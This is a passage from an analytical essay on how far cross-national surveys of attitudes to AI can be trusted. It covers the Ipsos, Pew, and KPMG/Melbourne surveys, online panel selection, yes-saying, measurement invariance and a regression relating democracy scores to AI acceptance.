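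The second step, from experience to worry, is harder to defend, because the better-informed people within a country are often the more excited ones. Taking the South Korean figures as a guide, suppose that people everywhere who have heard a lot about AI were 20 points more likely to be mainly excited than everyone else. In Kenya 12% of adults have heard a lot, and in Japan 53%. Japan's greater awareness would then raise its excited share by about 8 points relative to Kenya's, but the shares are nearly equal, at 17% in Kenya and 16% in Japan. Some other difference between the two countries would have to offset the 8 points, and more knowledge of AI is unlikely to be that difference.

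Experience with AI is also hard to measure. In the 2023 Ipsos survey, more than 70% of respondents in Indonesia and Malaysia said they knew which products and services use AI, compared with 35% in Belgium, New Zealand and the United States. Respondents in the richer countries claimed less knowledge, but within countries, more affluent respondents claimed more, so the relationship with income reverses here too.

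Pew's figures do not refute the explanation, since enthusiasts may read more about AI. Interviewing the same people several times would show whether they grow more worried after learning more. It would be better still to run an experiment in rich and poor countries, giving a random half of respondents an account of AI's known risks and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

Generative AI automates service tasks that are more common in developed economies. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* supports this, reporting that jobs in low-income countries are less likely to be affected than jobs in high-income ones. If people worry because their own jobs are at risk, office and professional workers should be more worried than manual workers in the same country. But office and professional workers tend to be better paid and better educated,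 and Ipsos finds those groups more positive about AI.

The match is not exact, because an affected job may become easier instead of disappearing. A lawyer who drafts contracts faster and a call-centre worker whose employer buys a chatbot both have jobs that AI can affect. Average attitudes by income cannot distinguish these two cases, so a proper test needs each respondent's occupation.

Differences in jobs could explain only part of the gap between the most and least excited countries. Excitement is 50 percentage points higher in India than in Britain. If 60% of British respondents and 20% of Indian respondents had jobs that AI could affect, and people in the same kind of job felt the same way in both countries, excitement would have to be 125 points lower among people in affected jobs than among everyone else to produce that gap, which is impossible. If it were 30 points lower, the job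 mix would account for 12 of the 50 points. Worry could still spread through newspapers and politics to people whose own jobs are safe, but then the cause would be national opinion rather than the respondent's own job.

Comparisons among rich countries are also hard to reconcile with any of the three accounts. *What is Work For?* surveyed workers of four nationalities in June and July 2026, and Danish workers were the least afraid that AI would replace them personally. They were also optimistic on balance about its effect on the economy (a net score of +24). In Britain, attitudes to AI's impact on jobs had a net score of −36, and only 14% expected its economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. Denmark is richer than Britain, and both are service economies. Use of AI does not explain the difference either. The Economics Observatory cites Microsoft estimates of under 30% in Denmark, about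 35% in the United Kingdom and over 60% in Singapore, so the two optimistic countries have the lowest and highest rates of use among the three.

Job loss may be less frightening where the state replaces more of a worker's income. *What is Work For?* finds Americans more inclined than people elsewhere to stress self-reliance over public insurance, which would fit their wariness of AI. But a comparison of four countries cannot separate the effect of welfare policy from the other differences between Denmark and the United States.

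### What companies and ministries can use the chart for

A company advertising an AI assistant in the United States would choose less receptive customers if it assumed that the pattern in the GDP chart also held for individuals. It might see that people in poorer countries are keener on AI and target households with incomes below $50,000. By Quinnipiac's figures, about 260 of every 1,000 people in those households expect AI to do them more good than harm, compared with about 600 of every 1,000 in households above $200,000.

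A labour ministry in a rich country could make a similar mistake with worse consequences. If officials think worry about AI is a concern of the affluent, they may consult mostly professionals and assume that poorer workers already welcome the technology. In the American data, 59% of people in low-income households expect AI to do them more harm than good. Low-income workers are also the least likely to tell Ipsos that AI has saved them time.

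The chart also doesn't show how opinion changes as a country grows richer. Malaysia is close to the $36,000 line, but crossing it would not necessarily reduce public support for AI. Richer countries differ from Malaysia in more than income, and the publics in Singapore and South Korea are still optimistic or excited about AI even though both countries have crossed the line. To find out whether growth changes opinion, researchers would need to follow the same countries over many years.

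The chart is useful for decisions about whole countries. A company deciding whether to launch a consumer AI product in India or Canada can reasonably expect a warmer reception in India, at least among the urban Indians whom Ipsos mostly interviews. A government negotiating an international agreement on AI can use the rankings to judge how much caution other governments' voters will demand. For a country without a survey, GDP per person gives a rough first guess at public opinion on AI, and the guess is more accurate for poor countries than for rich ones.

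A country percentage can be the right prediction for one person if nothing else is known about them. If the Chinese sample represents the country's adults, someone picked at random has an 83% chance of being excited about AI products. Once the company or ministry knows the person's age, income or education, it needs to know how attitudes vary with those traits among people in China, which the GDP chart doesn't show.

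## The KPMG and University of Melbourne survey: who answers in each country

A national percentage describes a country's adults only if the people who answered resemble them. Readers can examine this in the University of Melbourne and KPMG trust survey because the researchers published the age and education of every national sample. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents in each country, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). They randomly assigned each respondent to questions about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. They measured trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it.

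The researchers used the International Monetary Fund's classification to divide the countries into 17 emerging and 30 advanced economies. The two groups differed on almost everything the survey measured.

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI at least moderately | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Use AI regularly at work (employees) | 72% | 49% |
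| Have had some AI training or education | 50% | 32% |

The survey's "regular" users include people who use AI only once every few months. Across all 47 countries, 66% were regular users by this definition, but only 38% used AI weekly or daily.

### How an online panel selects people

The researchers recruited respondents through Dynata, which supplies online panels. To appear in the results, a person had to have internet access, join a panel, accept the invitation and belong to a group that the researchers still needed. Quotas for these groups matched each sample to national statistics on age, gender and region, to within 5 percentage points in most countries. The quotas did not cover education, income or interest in technology.

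A survey's sampling frame is the pool from which it draws respondents. In a country where nearly everyone is online, many kinds of people can join a panel, but where internet access is scarcer, the frame leaves out much of the population, mostly people who are poorer, older, less educated and more rural. The resulting coverage error is the share of adults the frame misses multiplied by the difference in attitude between those it covers and those it misses.

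Suppose that trust in AI is the same in two countries, and that in both, people a panel can reach are 30 points more likely to trust AI than people it cannot. If the panel misses 5% of adults in one country, the survey overstates trust there by 1.5 points. If it misses 60% in the other, the survey overstates trust by 18 points. The two countries would appear to be 16.5 points apart, close to the 18-point gap that Gillespie and colleagues found between emerging and advanced economies. Interviewing more people from the same panels would not reduce this error, and the usual margin of error, about 3 points for a sample of 1,000, does not include it.

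Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples from emerging economies tended to contain too many graduates, while in most advanced economies the share of graduates broadly matched the population. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than the general population, and in eight countries, including China and Egypt, the researchers had difficulty reaching people over 65. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian sample, which was disproportionately urban and highly educated, may overstate exposure to AI in the country's workforce.

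The published profiles show how far this went. In the table, graduates are respondents with an undergraduate or postgraduate degree.

| Country | Graduates in the sample | Willing to trust AI | Use AI regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 87% | 76% | 92% |
| Egypt | 82% | 71% | 90% |
| Nigeria | 78% | 79% | 92% |
| China | 76% | 68% | 89% |
| South Korea | 73% | 44% | 61% |
| Ireland | 53% | 38% | 56% |
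| South Africa | 46% | 62% | 83% |
| Germany | 31% | 32% | 51% |

Gillespie and colleagues single out six emerging economies for consistently high use, trust and acceptance of AI: India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Egypt. These six countries also have the largest shares of graduates in their samples. The correlation between the graduate share of the sample and the share willing to trust AI is 0.81 among the 17 emerging economies and 0.41 among the 30 advanced economies.

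These correlations are at the country level, so they do not show how much more graduates trust AI than other people do. A line fitted through the 17 emerging economies implies a difference of about 53 points, which is implausibly large. Part of the correlation probably reflects other things that the six countries share. Education alone does not determine the results, since South Korea's sample has many more graduates than South Africa's but much less trust in AI.

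Sample selection probably inflated the trust and use figures for emerging economies. Across the whole survey, younger people, graduates and people with higher incomes reported more trust in AI and more use of it. If the same holds in India or Nigeria, a sample with too many such people will overstate trust and use there, and make the negative relationship between national wealth and trust look steeper than it is.

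Selection can also distort comparisons within a country, though probably in the other direction. A Nigerian without a degree who has joined an online panel is likely to be more comfortable with technology than most Nigerians without degrees. The gap in trust between graduates and non-graduates may therefore be smaller on the panel than in the population. Access to all 48,340 individual answers would not solve this problem, because people who don't join online panels are not in the data.

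### What controlling for age and education can repair

Gillespie and colleagues tested whether age and education explained the differences between countries. They used a multivariate analysis of covariance, which estimated how far groups would differ on several measures if their members had the same age and education. The differences between emerging and advanced economies, and between individual countries, remained significant and large enough to matter. The researchers concluded that differences in age or education between the samples do not fully account for the gaps.

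Nigerians still trusted AI more than Germans when the analysis compared only young graduates from each country, so the larger share of young graduates among the Nigerian respondents cannot be the only reason for the difference. This matters for anyone who uses the survey to compare similar people, such as a software company that sells to graduates in both countries.

However, controlling for education could remove little of the gap. On average, graduates make up about 59% of the samples from emerging economies and 47% of those from advanced ones. Even if graduates everywhere were 30 points more likely than others to trust AI, this 12-point difference would account for less than 4 points of the 18-point gap. The gap would almost certainly have remained after the control, no matter how badly the samples matched their populations.

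The larger distortion comes from differences between each sample and its own population, which comparing samples cannot correct. Suppose graduates are 20% of adults in the emerging economies and, as before, are 30 points more likely to trust AI. Reducing their share of the sample from 59% to 20% would lower the trust figure for these countries from 57% to about 45%. The figure for advanced economies would hardly change, because those samples already had roughly the right share of graduates. The gap would shrink from 18 points to about 6. If graduates were only 10 points more likely to trust AI, it would shrink to about 14.

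Survey researchers make this kind of correction by weighting, which counts each respondent from an underrepresented group more heavily. Gillespie and colleagues could use the individual answers to measure how much trust varies with education in each country, then publish weighted figures beside the existing ones. They report in their appendix that the pattern held after the control, but they do not give adjusted percentages.

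Weighting would still leave some uncertainty. Only 13% of the Indian sample, or about 130 people, had no degree, and only about ten had not gone beyond lower secondary school. Those ten would have to represent a very large part of the Indian population, and weighting cannot make them resemble people with the same schooling who do not use the internet. The same problem affects traits that the control left out. Gillespie and colleagues write that online respondents in emerging economies are commonly younger, better educated, more urban and more affluent than the population, but the control covered only age and education.

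An analysis of covariance also usually assumes that the difference in trust between education levels is the same in every country. Pew found a large age gap in Greece but an insignificant one in India, which gives reason to doubt such assumptions.

For some purposes, controlling for age removes too much. Nigeria's population is young, and if young people trust AI more, that is one reason its public is more trusting than Germany's. A minister who wants to know what Nigerians think needs a sample with the right share of young people, not an estimate of what Nigerians would think if they were as old as Germans. Researchers have since used these country figures in a regression on democracy, so any errors in the samples affect that analysis too.

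### Surveyed use and measured use

According to Gillespie and colleagues, emerging economies "are leading the way in terms of AI adoption". Stanford HAI points out that this contrasts with other data in the same AI Index, in which the share of a country's people who use AI rises strongly with GDP per person.

The main source for population-level use is Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population.

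On this measure, the Global North is ahead. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that 24.7% of the working-age population there used AI in the second half of 2025, and that use had grown nearly twice as fast as in the Global South. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide figure before the first quarter of 2026 at 16.3%, so the South's must have been lower. The survey shows the opposite order, with 80% of people in emerging economies using AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones.

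For individual countries, Microsoft's estimates are lower than the survey's, even though they are more than a year newer.

| Country | Regular use, survey (2024–25) | Share using generative AI, Microsoft (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 91% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 73% | 63.4% |
| Norway | 71% | 48.6% |
| Ireland | 56% | 48.4% |
| United States | 53% | 31.3% |
| France | 51% | 47.8% |

The two sources rank these six countries in almost the same order, except that France and the United States swap places. All six are rich and have widespread internet access. The UAE counts as an emerging economy in the survey, but it tops both lists, so it is not part of the contradiction. The contradiction comes from countries such as India and Nigeria, where the panel can reach only a limited part of the population.

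Both sources could be right about what they measure. Suppose that in a poor country 15% of working-age people resemble the members of an online panel, and 90% of them use AI, compared with 3% of everyone else. A panel survey would report that 90% use AI, although the true share of the working-age population is 16%. Suppose also that in a rich country 85% of people resemble panel members, and 50% of them use AI, compared with 10% of the rest. The survey would report 50%, and the true share would be 44%. The poor country would then lead by 40 points in the survey even though its true share is 28 points lower.

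The comparison of AI use at work is especially sensitive to selection, because it covers only people with jobs. Of the employees surveyed, 32% had professional or skilled occupations, 22% were managers, and only 14% did manual work. Farmers, market traders and casual labourers make up much of the workforce in India and Nigeria, and few of them are likely to answer online questionnaires. The 72% figure for AI use at work in emerging economies is therefore better evidence about office workers there than about workers in general.

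Microsoft's estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports limited coverage. Microsoft also has to infer use on devices that do not run its software. If people in poorer countries use AI mainly on phones and the adjustment for this is too small, the estimates will understate their use. The survey asked about AI tools of any kind, while Microsoft counts only generative AI. But only a very large error could explain the gap between a share below 16% and one near 80%.

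National wealth does not explain all the variation in Microsoft's figures either. The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026) quotes Stanford's finding that AI use is well above what GDP per person would predict in the UAE and Singapore, and below it in the United States and Denmark.

Gillespie and colleagues are more careful about who leads in adoption in an endnote than in their summary. They write that a robust answer needs a different method from a survey of public attitudes, and that their conclusions reflect what respondents reported. Microsoft's figures are therefore the better guide to how many people in a country use AI, but they do not measure trust, so they cannot show whether the survey's trust gap is also too large.

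### Fifteen Ipsos samples against seventeen

The Ipsos AI Monitor has the same problem. Ipsos states that 15 of the 32 samples in its 2026 edition are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the country's population. In those 15 countries, an average of about 63% of respondents say that products and services using AI excite them, compared with about 40% in the other 17.

This 23-point difference is large compared with the spread between countries. Dividing the 32 countries into these groups of 15 and 17 accounts for roughly half of the variance in their excitement, so one could guess a country's excitement fairly well from Ipsos's note on its sample alone.

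Sampling may not have caused the difference. Most of the 15 are middle-income countries, so dividing countries by sample quality also largely divides them by wealth. If people in poorer countries really are more excited about AI, the 15 would have higher averages even with perfect samples. Country percentages cannot distinguish these explanations because too few rich countries have selective samples and too few poor countries have representative ones.

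Ireland and Israel are rich countries among the 15 with selective samples, but their respondents are less excited than the average for that group, so a selective sample is not enough to produce a high figure. South Korea is among the 17, and 74% of its respondents are excited, well above the average of the selective samples. Gillespie and colleagues found almost the same share, 75%, using a different online panel and a different question. Something other than Ipsos's sampling must account for South Korea's enthusiasm.

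Data from three countries are not enough to determine how much of the 23-point gap is due to sampling, but the formula for coverage error gives a sense of scale. If the 15 samples miss half of the adults in their countries, and the missing half are 10 points less excited, the true average is 58% and the gap is 18 points. If the missing half are 30 points less excited, the average falls to 48% and the gap to 8 points. The gap would disappear only if the missing half were 46 points less excited, which is more than the 34-point difference between the richest and poorest American households in the share expecting AI to do them more good than harm. Selection probably exaggerates the gap between the two groups of countries, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

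### Other ways of finding respondents

The United Nations Development Programme surveyed 21 countries for its 2025 report on human development. About two thirds of respondents in countries with low or medium human development, a measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy, expected to use AI for education, health or work within the next year. India and Nigeria are both in this group, and in the Melbourne survey 92% of respondents in each country said they already used AI regularly. The questions differ, and the two-thirds figure is an average over several countries, but the results would still be hard to reconcile if both described whole populations.

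The World Values Survey depends less on internet access because it mostly interviews people face to face. Telephone and face-to-face interviews can still miss people, such as those in remote areas or in households that refuse to take part. But the people they miss are less likely to be those who have never used AI, and in a survey about AI, losing that group matters more than a similar loss of any other.

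At the other extreme, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, studied the views of more than 80,000 Claude users. All of them had chosen to use an AI product and then to answer questions about AI, so people who avoid AI because they distrust it could not take part. A random sample of 80,000 would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but that precision would apply only to the kind of user who takes part.

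Comparing countries within such a study is even harder, because how much users differ from the rest of the population varies by country. In a country where half of adults use AI chatbots, Claude users may be fairly ordinary people, but where only one in twenty does, they are more likely to be programmers, students and enthusiasts. If users in the second country were more optimistic, that could be because only its keenest people had signed up. The study is good evidence of what Claude users hope for and worry about, and a company could reasonably use it to improve its product, but a government could not use it to learn what its citizens think of AI.

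## Trust in AI and trust in people: whether answers are comparable

Even a perfect sample of every country's adults would not make their answers comparable, because people in different countries may understand a question differently or agree with statements more readily. Two statements in the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor illustrate the problem, one about trusting AI not to discriminate or show bias toward any group and the other about trusting people not to. Across the 32 countries, the percentages who agree with the two statements correlate at 0.81. If the countries were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 0.64 to 0.90, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

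The correlation could arise because people in more trusting societies extend that trust to machines. But it would also appear if people in some countries tended to agree with whatever statement a pollster put to them, or if Ipsos's panels in some countries contained unusually trusting people. In either of those cases, the percentages would be a weaker measure of national differences in trust than they seem.

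### Trust in most people

A question in a different format can test whether general trust explains the Ipsos correlation. In its *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether most people can or can't be trusted. Respondents had to choose between two opposing views, so a habit of agreeing could not raise the result. If general trust does explain the correlation, countries with high figures in Pew's survey should also have high figures in the Ipsos table.

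Across the 22 countries in both surveys, the share who told Pew that most people can be trusted is negatively correlated with the share who trust people not to discriminate (−0.43) and with the share who trust AI not to (−0.70). With only 22 countries, the first correlation is barely distinguishable from zero. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports that a median of 59% of adults in high-income countries think most people can be trusted, compared with 27% in middle-income countries.

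Sweden has the highest figure in Pew's survey, at 83%, but the lowest in the Ipsos table for trusting people not to discriminate, at 24%. Ipsos's choice of respondents can't explain this. *Interpersonal Trust Around the World* (2022), which used the same online platform, found that 47% of Swedes said most people can be trusted, one of the highest figures among 30 countries. Only 13% of Malaysians said so, yet in 2026, 61% of Malaysians said they trust people not to discriminate. Interviewing methods are also an unlikely cause. Pew mostly interviews by telephone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones, but when it used both methods in Hungary and Poland in 2024, the results differed by 3 points in Hungary and were the same in Poland.

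The questions probably measure different things. In Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform*, 38% of respondents in India say that most people can be trusted, but 88% rate the morality and ethics of people in their country as good. In Kenya, the figures are 20% and 72%. A person can be wary of strangers and still think their compatriots are decent. Similarly, a Swede who trusts most people might doubt that they treat every group fairly, especially if discrimination is a prominent subject of public debate. Both Ipsos statements mention discrimination, so such debate could lower agreement with both.

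These comparisons are between countries, so they don't rule out a link between trust in people and trust in AI among individuals. Pew Research Center found that in 12 mostly wealthier nations, people with higher incomes are more likely to trust others, and Ipsos found that people with higher incomes are more positive about AI. Within a rich country, people who trust others more may well also trust AI more, even though countries with more trust in people tend to have less trust in AI.

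### Yes-saying

Acquiescence, or yes-saying, is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the ends of a scale over the middle. Survey researchers have generally found both to be more common in poorer countries and among people with less schooling. They have also linked acquiescence to collectivist cultures, where open disagreement may seem impolite. There are exceptions, such as respondents in Japan, who tend to favour the middle of a scale.

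Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, asked people to rate their trust in AI from 1 to 7. The standard deviation of the answers was lowest in Japan, at 1.22, and highest in South Africa, at 1.70. Opinion may really be more divided in South Africa, or people there may be more inclined to choose the ends of the scale. Extreme responding matters less for a percentage that combines strong and mild agreement, but acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement, still raises that percentage.

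Yes-saying alone can create a correlation between countries. In the invented survey below, 0% of respondents in country A, 20% in B and 40% in C agree with any statement they are given. Everyone else answers sincerely. In every country, 40% of these sincere respondents agree with each statement about trust. Among them, excitement about AI is 30% in A, 45% in B and 60% in C, while nervousness is 70%, 55% and 40%.

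| Country | Yes-sayers | Trust AI | Trust people | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 52% | 52% | 56% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 64% | 64% | 76% | 64% |

Sincere trust is the same in every country, but the two trust columns are perfectly correlated. Data on individuals would not remove the problem, because yes-sayers also create a correlation within each country. In C, individuals' answers to the two trust statements would have a correlation of about 0.38 even if their sincere answers were unrelated.

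If countries differed only in yes-saying, the percentage who agree that AI excites them and the percentage who agree that it makes them nervous would rise together, because yes-sayers agree with both statements. Across the 32 countries in 2026, the correlation between the two was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. Stanford HAI also notes that the two did not align closely in the 2025 data. Differences in yes-saying are therefore not the main reason that excitement is so much higher in some countries than in others.

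But the result does not rule out yes-saying. Excitement and nervousness are opposing feelings, so sincere answers might produce a strongly negative correlation, which yes-saying would weaken. In the invented survey, sincere nervousness falls by 30 points from A to C, but measured nervousness falls by only 6.

A habit of agreeing distorts changes over time less, because the habit is unlikely to change much in a year. According to Stanford HAI, nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only 2. A stronger habit of agreeing would have raised both by more similar amounts, so a real change of opinion is more likely, unless Ipsos interviewed different kinds of people in the two years.

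Ipsos adds that in many cases the same people feel both emotions, but country percentages cannot show this. In 2025, 53% of all respondents were excited and 52% were nervous, so the share who were both could have been anywhere from 5% to 52%. Individual answers show how many people reported both emotions, but not why, because someone with mixed feelings and someone who tends to agree with any statement would give the same answers. Mixed feelings are common in some places, such as South Korea, where most adults told Pew that they were equally concerned and excited, in response to a question that did not ask them to agree with anything.

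A pair of opposing statements can give a rough measure of yes-saying. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI. They also asked how much people agreed, from 1 to 7, with the statements that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests and that military force is never justified. If these were exact opposites and people answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8. The sums were 8.46 in Germany, 8.61 in France and 8.43 in the United Kingdom. This suggests that yes-saying adds 0.2 to 0.3 points to each answer, though some people may see no contradiction in agreeing with both. Because the amounts are similar, yes-saying would barely affect comparisons among these three countries. But all three are rich and European, and yes-saying probably differs most between rich and poor countries.

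The signs of yes-saying are stronger in the twelve-country study, which includes some poorer countries. Respondents rated favourable statements about technology, such as that it helps them feel close to others, and unfavourable ones, such as that it makes them do things they don't want to do. Cvetkovic and colleagues reverse-scored the unfavourable statements, so a high score means more autonomy. Countries' average scores for closeness and autonomy correlate at −0.77, which means that countries where people more often accepted the favourable statements also tended to be those where people more often accepted the unfavourable ones. Yes-saying would produce this pattern, but so would heavier use of technology, which may bring people closer to others and also leave them feeling less in control.

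Jungherr and colleagues expected individuals who see greater risks in AI to support its military use less, but found that they supported it slightly more. They suggest that some people see military AI as risky but strategically necessary. Yes-saying, here a tendency to choose high numbers throughout a questionnaire, could also contribute to this result.

People also differ in their willingness to give an opinion. The share of respondents who chose "cannot assess" on military AI ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. If half of the people with an opinion in each country supported a policy, a pollster who calculated support as a share of everyone interviewed would report about 47% in China and 36% in France. That 11-point gap would come entirely from the difference in "cannot assess" answers.

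### People on the same panels

Online panels in poorer countries include too many urban graduates. If these graduates trust both AI and other people more than the rest of the population does, the panels will overstate both kinds of trust. In the 2022 Ipsos survey, India ranked second for trust in most people, above the Netherlands. In Pew's nationally representative survey, 38% of people in India and 79% in the Netherlands trusted most people. The surveys asked different questions in different years, but Ipsos's selective Indian sample probably explains much of the discrepancy between them.

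Selection and yes-saying may partly offset each other, because people with less schooling are more prone to agree with statements, and panels in poorer countries tend to miss these people.

The results of Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that the choice of panel matters too. Norstat recruited respondents in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland, and Dynata recruited them in Australia, Brazil, Japan, Portugal, South Africa and the United States. Average trust in AI ranges from 3.01 to 3.37 in the Norstat countries and from 3.42 to 4.55 in the Dynata countries. The two groups' ranges don't overlap for trust in companies that develop AI or trust in social media giants either.

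This does not prove a panel effect, since all the Norstat countries are European and only one of the Dynata countries is. But Portugal's average of 3.79 is well above Italy's 3.28, and it would be unwise to attribute that difference to Portuguese culture when different companies recruited the respondents in the two countries.

Across the twelve countries, average trust in AI and average trust in social media giants correlate at 0.97. The correlation is 0.83 among the six Norstat countries and 0.98 among the six Dynata ones, so the difference between the two survey companies does not create it. People may see AI and social media as products of the same industry, but yes-saying would also produce a correlation this high. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it measured each kind of trust with a single question.

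### Three grades of measurement invariance

With several questions about the same attitude, researchers can test whether a scale works in the same way everywhere, a condition called measurement invariance. The usual test starts from a model of each answer:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

The attitude is what the questions have in common. The loading is how much the expected answer changes when the attitude rises by one point, and the intercept is the expected answer when the attitude is zero. Suppose two countries have the same average attitude, 4, and the same loading, 0.8, but a question's intercept is 1.0 in one and 1.5 in the other. The average answers will be 4.2 and 4.7, a gap of half a point even though the average attitude is the same.

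Researchers fit this model to all countries at once, then require more of its parameters to be equal across countries at each step. They check how much worse the model fits each time, often with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the fit is good. By a common rule, if the CFI falls by more than 0.010, the equality added at that step does not hold. Jungherr and colleagues applied the test to six questions about support for military AI, treating them first as one scale and then as two, for lethal and non-lethal uses.

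| Grade | What must be the same in every country | What it permits | Fall in CFI, one scale | Fall in CFI, two scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Saying that the scale has the same structure | – | – |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Comparing slopes and correlations | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Comparing averages | 0.015 | 0.009 |

Metric invariance holds for both the single scale and the two separate ones, so we can compare how strongly support rises with perceived benefits of AI in China and in Germany. Scalar invariance fails for the single scale and only just holds for the two separate ones, so Jungherr and colleagues describe their country averages as approximate. These averages have a standard deviation of only about 0.28 points on the seven-point scale, so a half-point shift in the intercepts could move a country from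 the middle of the ranking to near the top.

Passing the test does not rule out yes-saying. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, all the intercepts rise together, and when the loadings are similar the shift will look like a real difference in attitude. Scales that mix favourable and unfavourable statements can reveal yes-saying, and so can anchoring vignettes. These are short fictional cases that everyone rates on the same scale as their own views.

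The test cannot be applied to the best-known figures on AI. Each Ipsos percentage comes from one statement, and a single answer cannot show whether countries differ in the attitude or in the intercept. The World Values Survey's single question on AI has the same limitation. Flanders and Nungsari checked whether their results depended on when each country's interviews took place or on which questions every country had answered. They got similar results, but they note that these checks do not establish that the questions mean the same in every language.

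Yang and Ma (2026) tested whether answers on a related subject, trust in scientists, are comparable across a larger set of countries. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, they reanalysed answers to 12 questions from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Configural and metric invariance held, but scalar invariance did not. They then used alignment, a method that estimates country averages while keeping differences in loadings and intercepts between countries as small as possible. It produced acceptable results for only two of the scale's four parts, benevolence and openness.

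The new ranking was very similar to the original (rank correlation 0.971), but 62 of the 68 countries changed position, by a median of 3 places and at most 15. The original study's association between trust in scientists and populist attitudes to science also disappeared.

Alignment itself caused little of this change. Dropping the other two parts of the scale without alignment also gave a rank correlation of 0.971 with the original and changed the rank of 62 countries. Aligning the remaining questions then moved 36 countries, usually by one place. The regression results did not differ significantly between the aligned and unaligned versions of the shorter scale. The choice of questions therefore affected the results more than alignment did, which is a warning for AI surveys that use only one question.

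### Whether a failed test invalidates a comparison

Invariance often fails in surveys of many countries, and researchers disagree about what to do when it does. The political scientist Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in 2023 that the problem is overstated, partly because the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends can make a test fail even when people everywhere understand the questions alike. Suppose that 60% of people in each of two countries agree with one statement, while 50% in the first country and 90% in the second agree with another. The correlation between the two answers can reach 0.82 in the first country but only 0.41 in the second. Welzel and colleagues would instead judge a scale by whether its country averages are related to other national characteristics as theory predicts.

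The sociologist Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that statistical models for answers in fixed categories can handle the limits of the scale. They also objected that checking country averages against other measures already assumes that the averages are comparable. Yang and Ma summarise their position as being that when invariance fails, averages, rankings and associations can change in ways that are hard to tell apart from real differences. The dispute has since spread to psychology. Kusano and colleagues argued in 2025 that invariance tests are rarely appropriate for comparing cultures, and Sterner and Goretzko defended the tests in 2026.

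The Ipsos correlation shows why Meuleman's objection matters. Someone who expected trust in AI to grow out of trust in people could cite the 0.81 as evidence that both statements work well across countries, but yes-saying would also produce that correlation by raising both percentages. A comparison with a measure that yes-saying cannot affect, such as Pew's choice between two views, is a much better check, and it does not show the expected relationship.

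Welzel's position is more convincing for large gaps, such as the one in excitement about AI products between China (83%) and Canada (26%). If sincere excitement were 26% in both countries, 77% of Chinese respondents would have to agree with every statement, whatever their views, to produce this gap. They would then also agree that AI makes them nervous, but fewer than half of Chinese respondents did so in 2025. A 3-point gap, such as the one between Britain and Canada, would appear if just 4% of British respondents agreed with everything and no Canadians did, even if sincere excitement were the same in both countries.

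## Democracy and AI acceptance: a regression on 47 countries

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used the Melbourne and KPMG survey to examine whether people in more democratic countries are warier of AI. They matched each of the survey's 47 country averages with the country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines 60 indicators of elections, government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Although 48,340 people answered the survey, the regression has only 47 data points, one for each country.

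Kiss and Rosa-García studied three outcomes. Acceptance comes from one question about how far people accept or approve of AI use, with answers from "not at all" to "completely". Perceived trustworthiness combines nine questions, for example on whether AI systems are accurate and safe to use. Trust, the survey's own measure, combines seven questions.

### Four regressions for each outcome

The simplest regression fits one line through the 47 points. The line is 4.07 − 0.133 × democracy score, so it predicts an average acceptance of 3.54 in a country that scores 4 and 2.87 in a country that scores 9.

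The second regression adds seven controls: the share of women, average age, the shares of people at four levels of education, and GDP per person. The third replaces these with three measures of AI literacy: how much people know about AI, how able they feel to use it, and the share who have had training. The fourth includes all 11 predictors. The table gives the democracy coefficient for each regression, with its standard error in brackets. A coefficient smaller than about twice its standard error is not significant at the usual 5% level. R² is the share of the variance between countries that the whole regression accounts for.

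| Controls | Acceptance | Trustworthiness | Trust | R² for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 (0.021) | −0.173 (0.020) | −0.179 (0.029) | 0.485 |
| Age, sex, education, GDP | −0.066 (0.029) | −0.104 (0.035) | −0.093 (0.052) | 0.778 |
| AI literacy | −0.034 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) | −0.051 (0.024) | 0.877 |
| All ten controls | −0.046 (0.018) | −0.068 (0.022) | −0.044 (0.032) | 0.919 |

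With all the controls, the coefficient for acceptance falls to about a third of its original size, and the coefficient for trust falls to a quarter and is no longer significant. Kiss and Rosa-García estimate that a country five points higher on the index would score 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on these outcomes.
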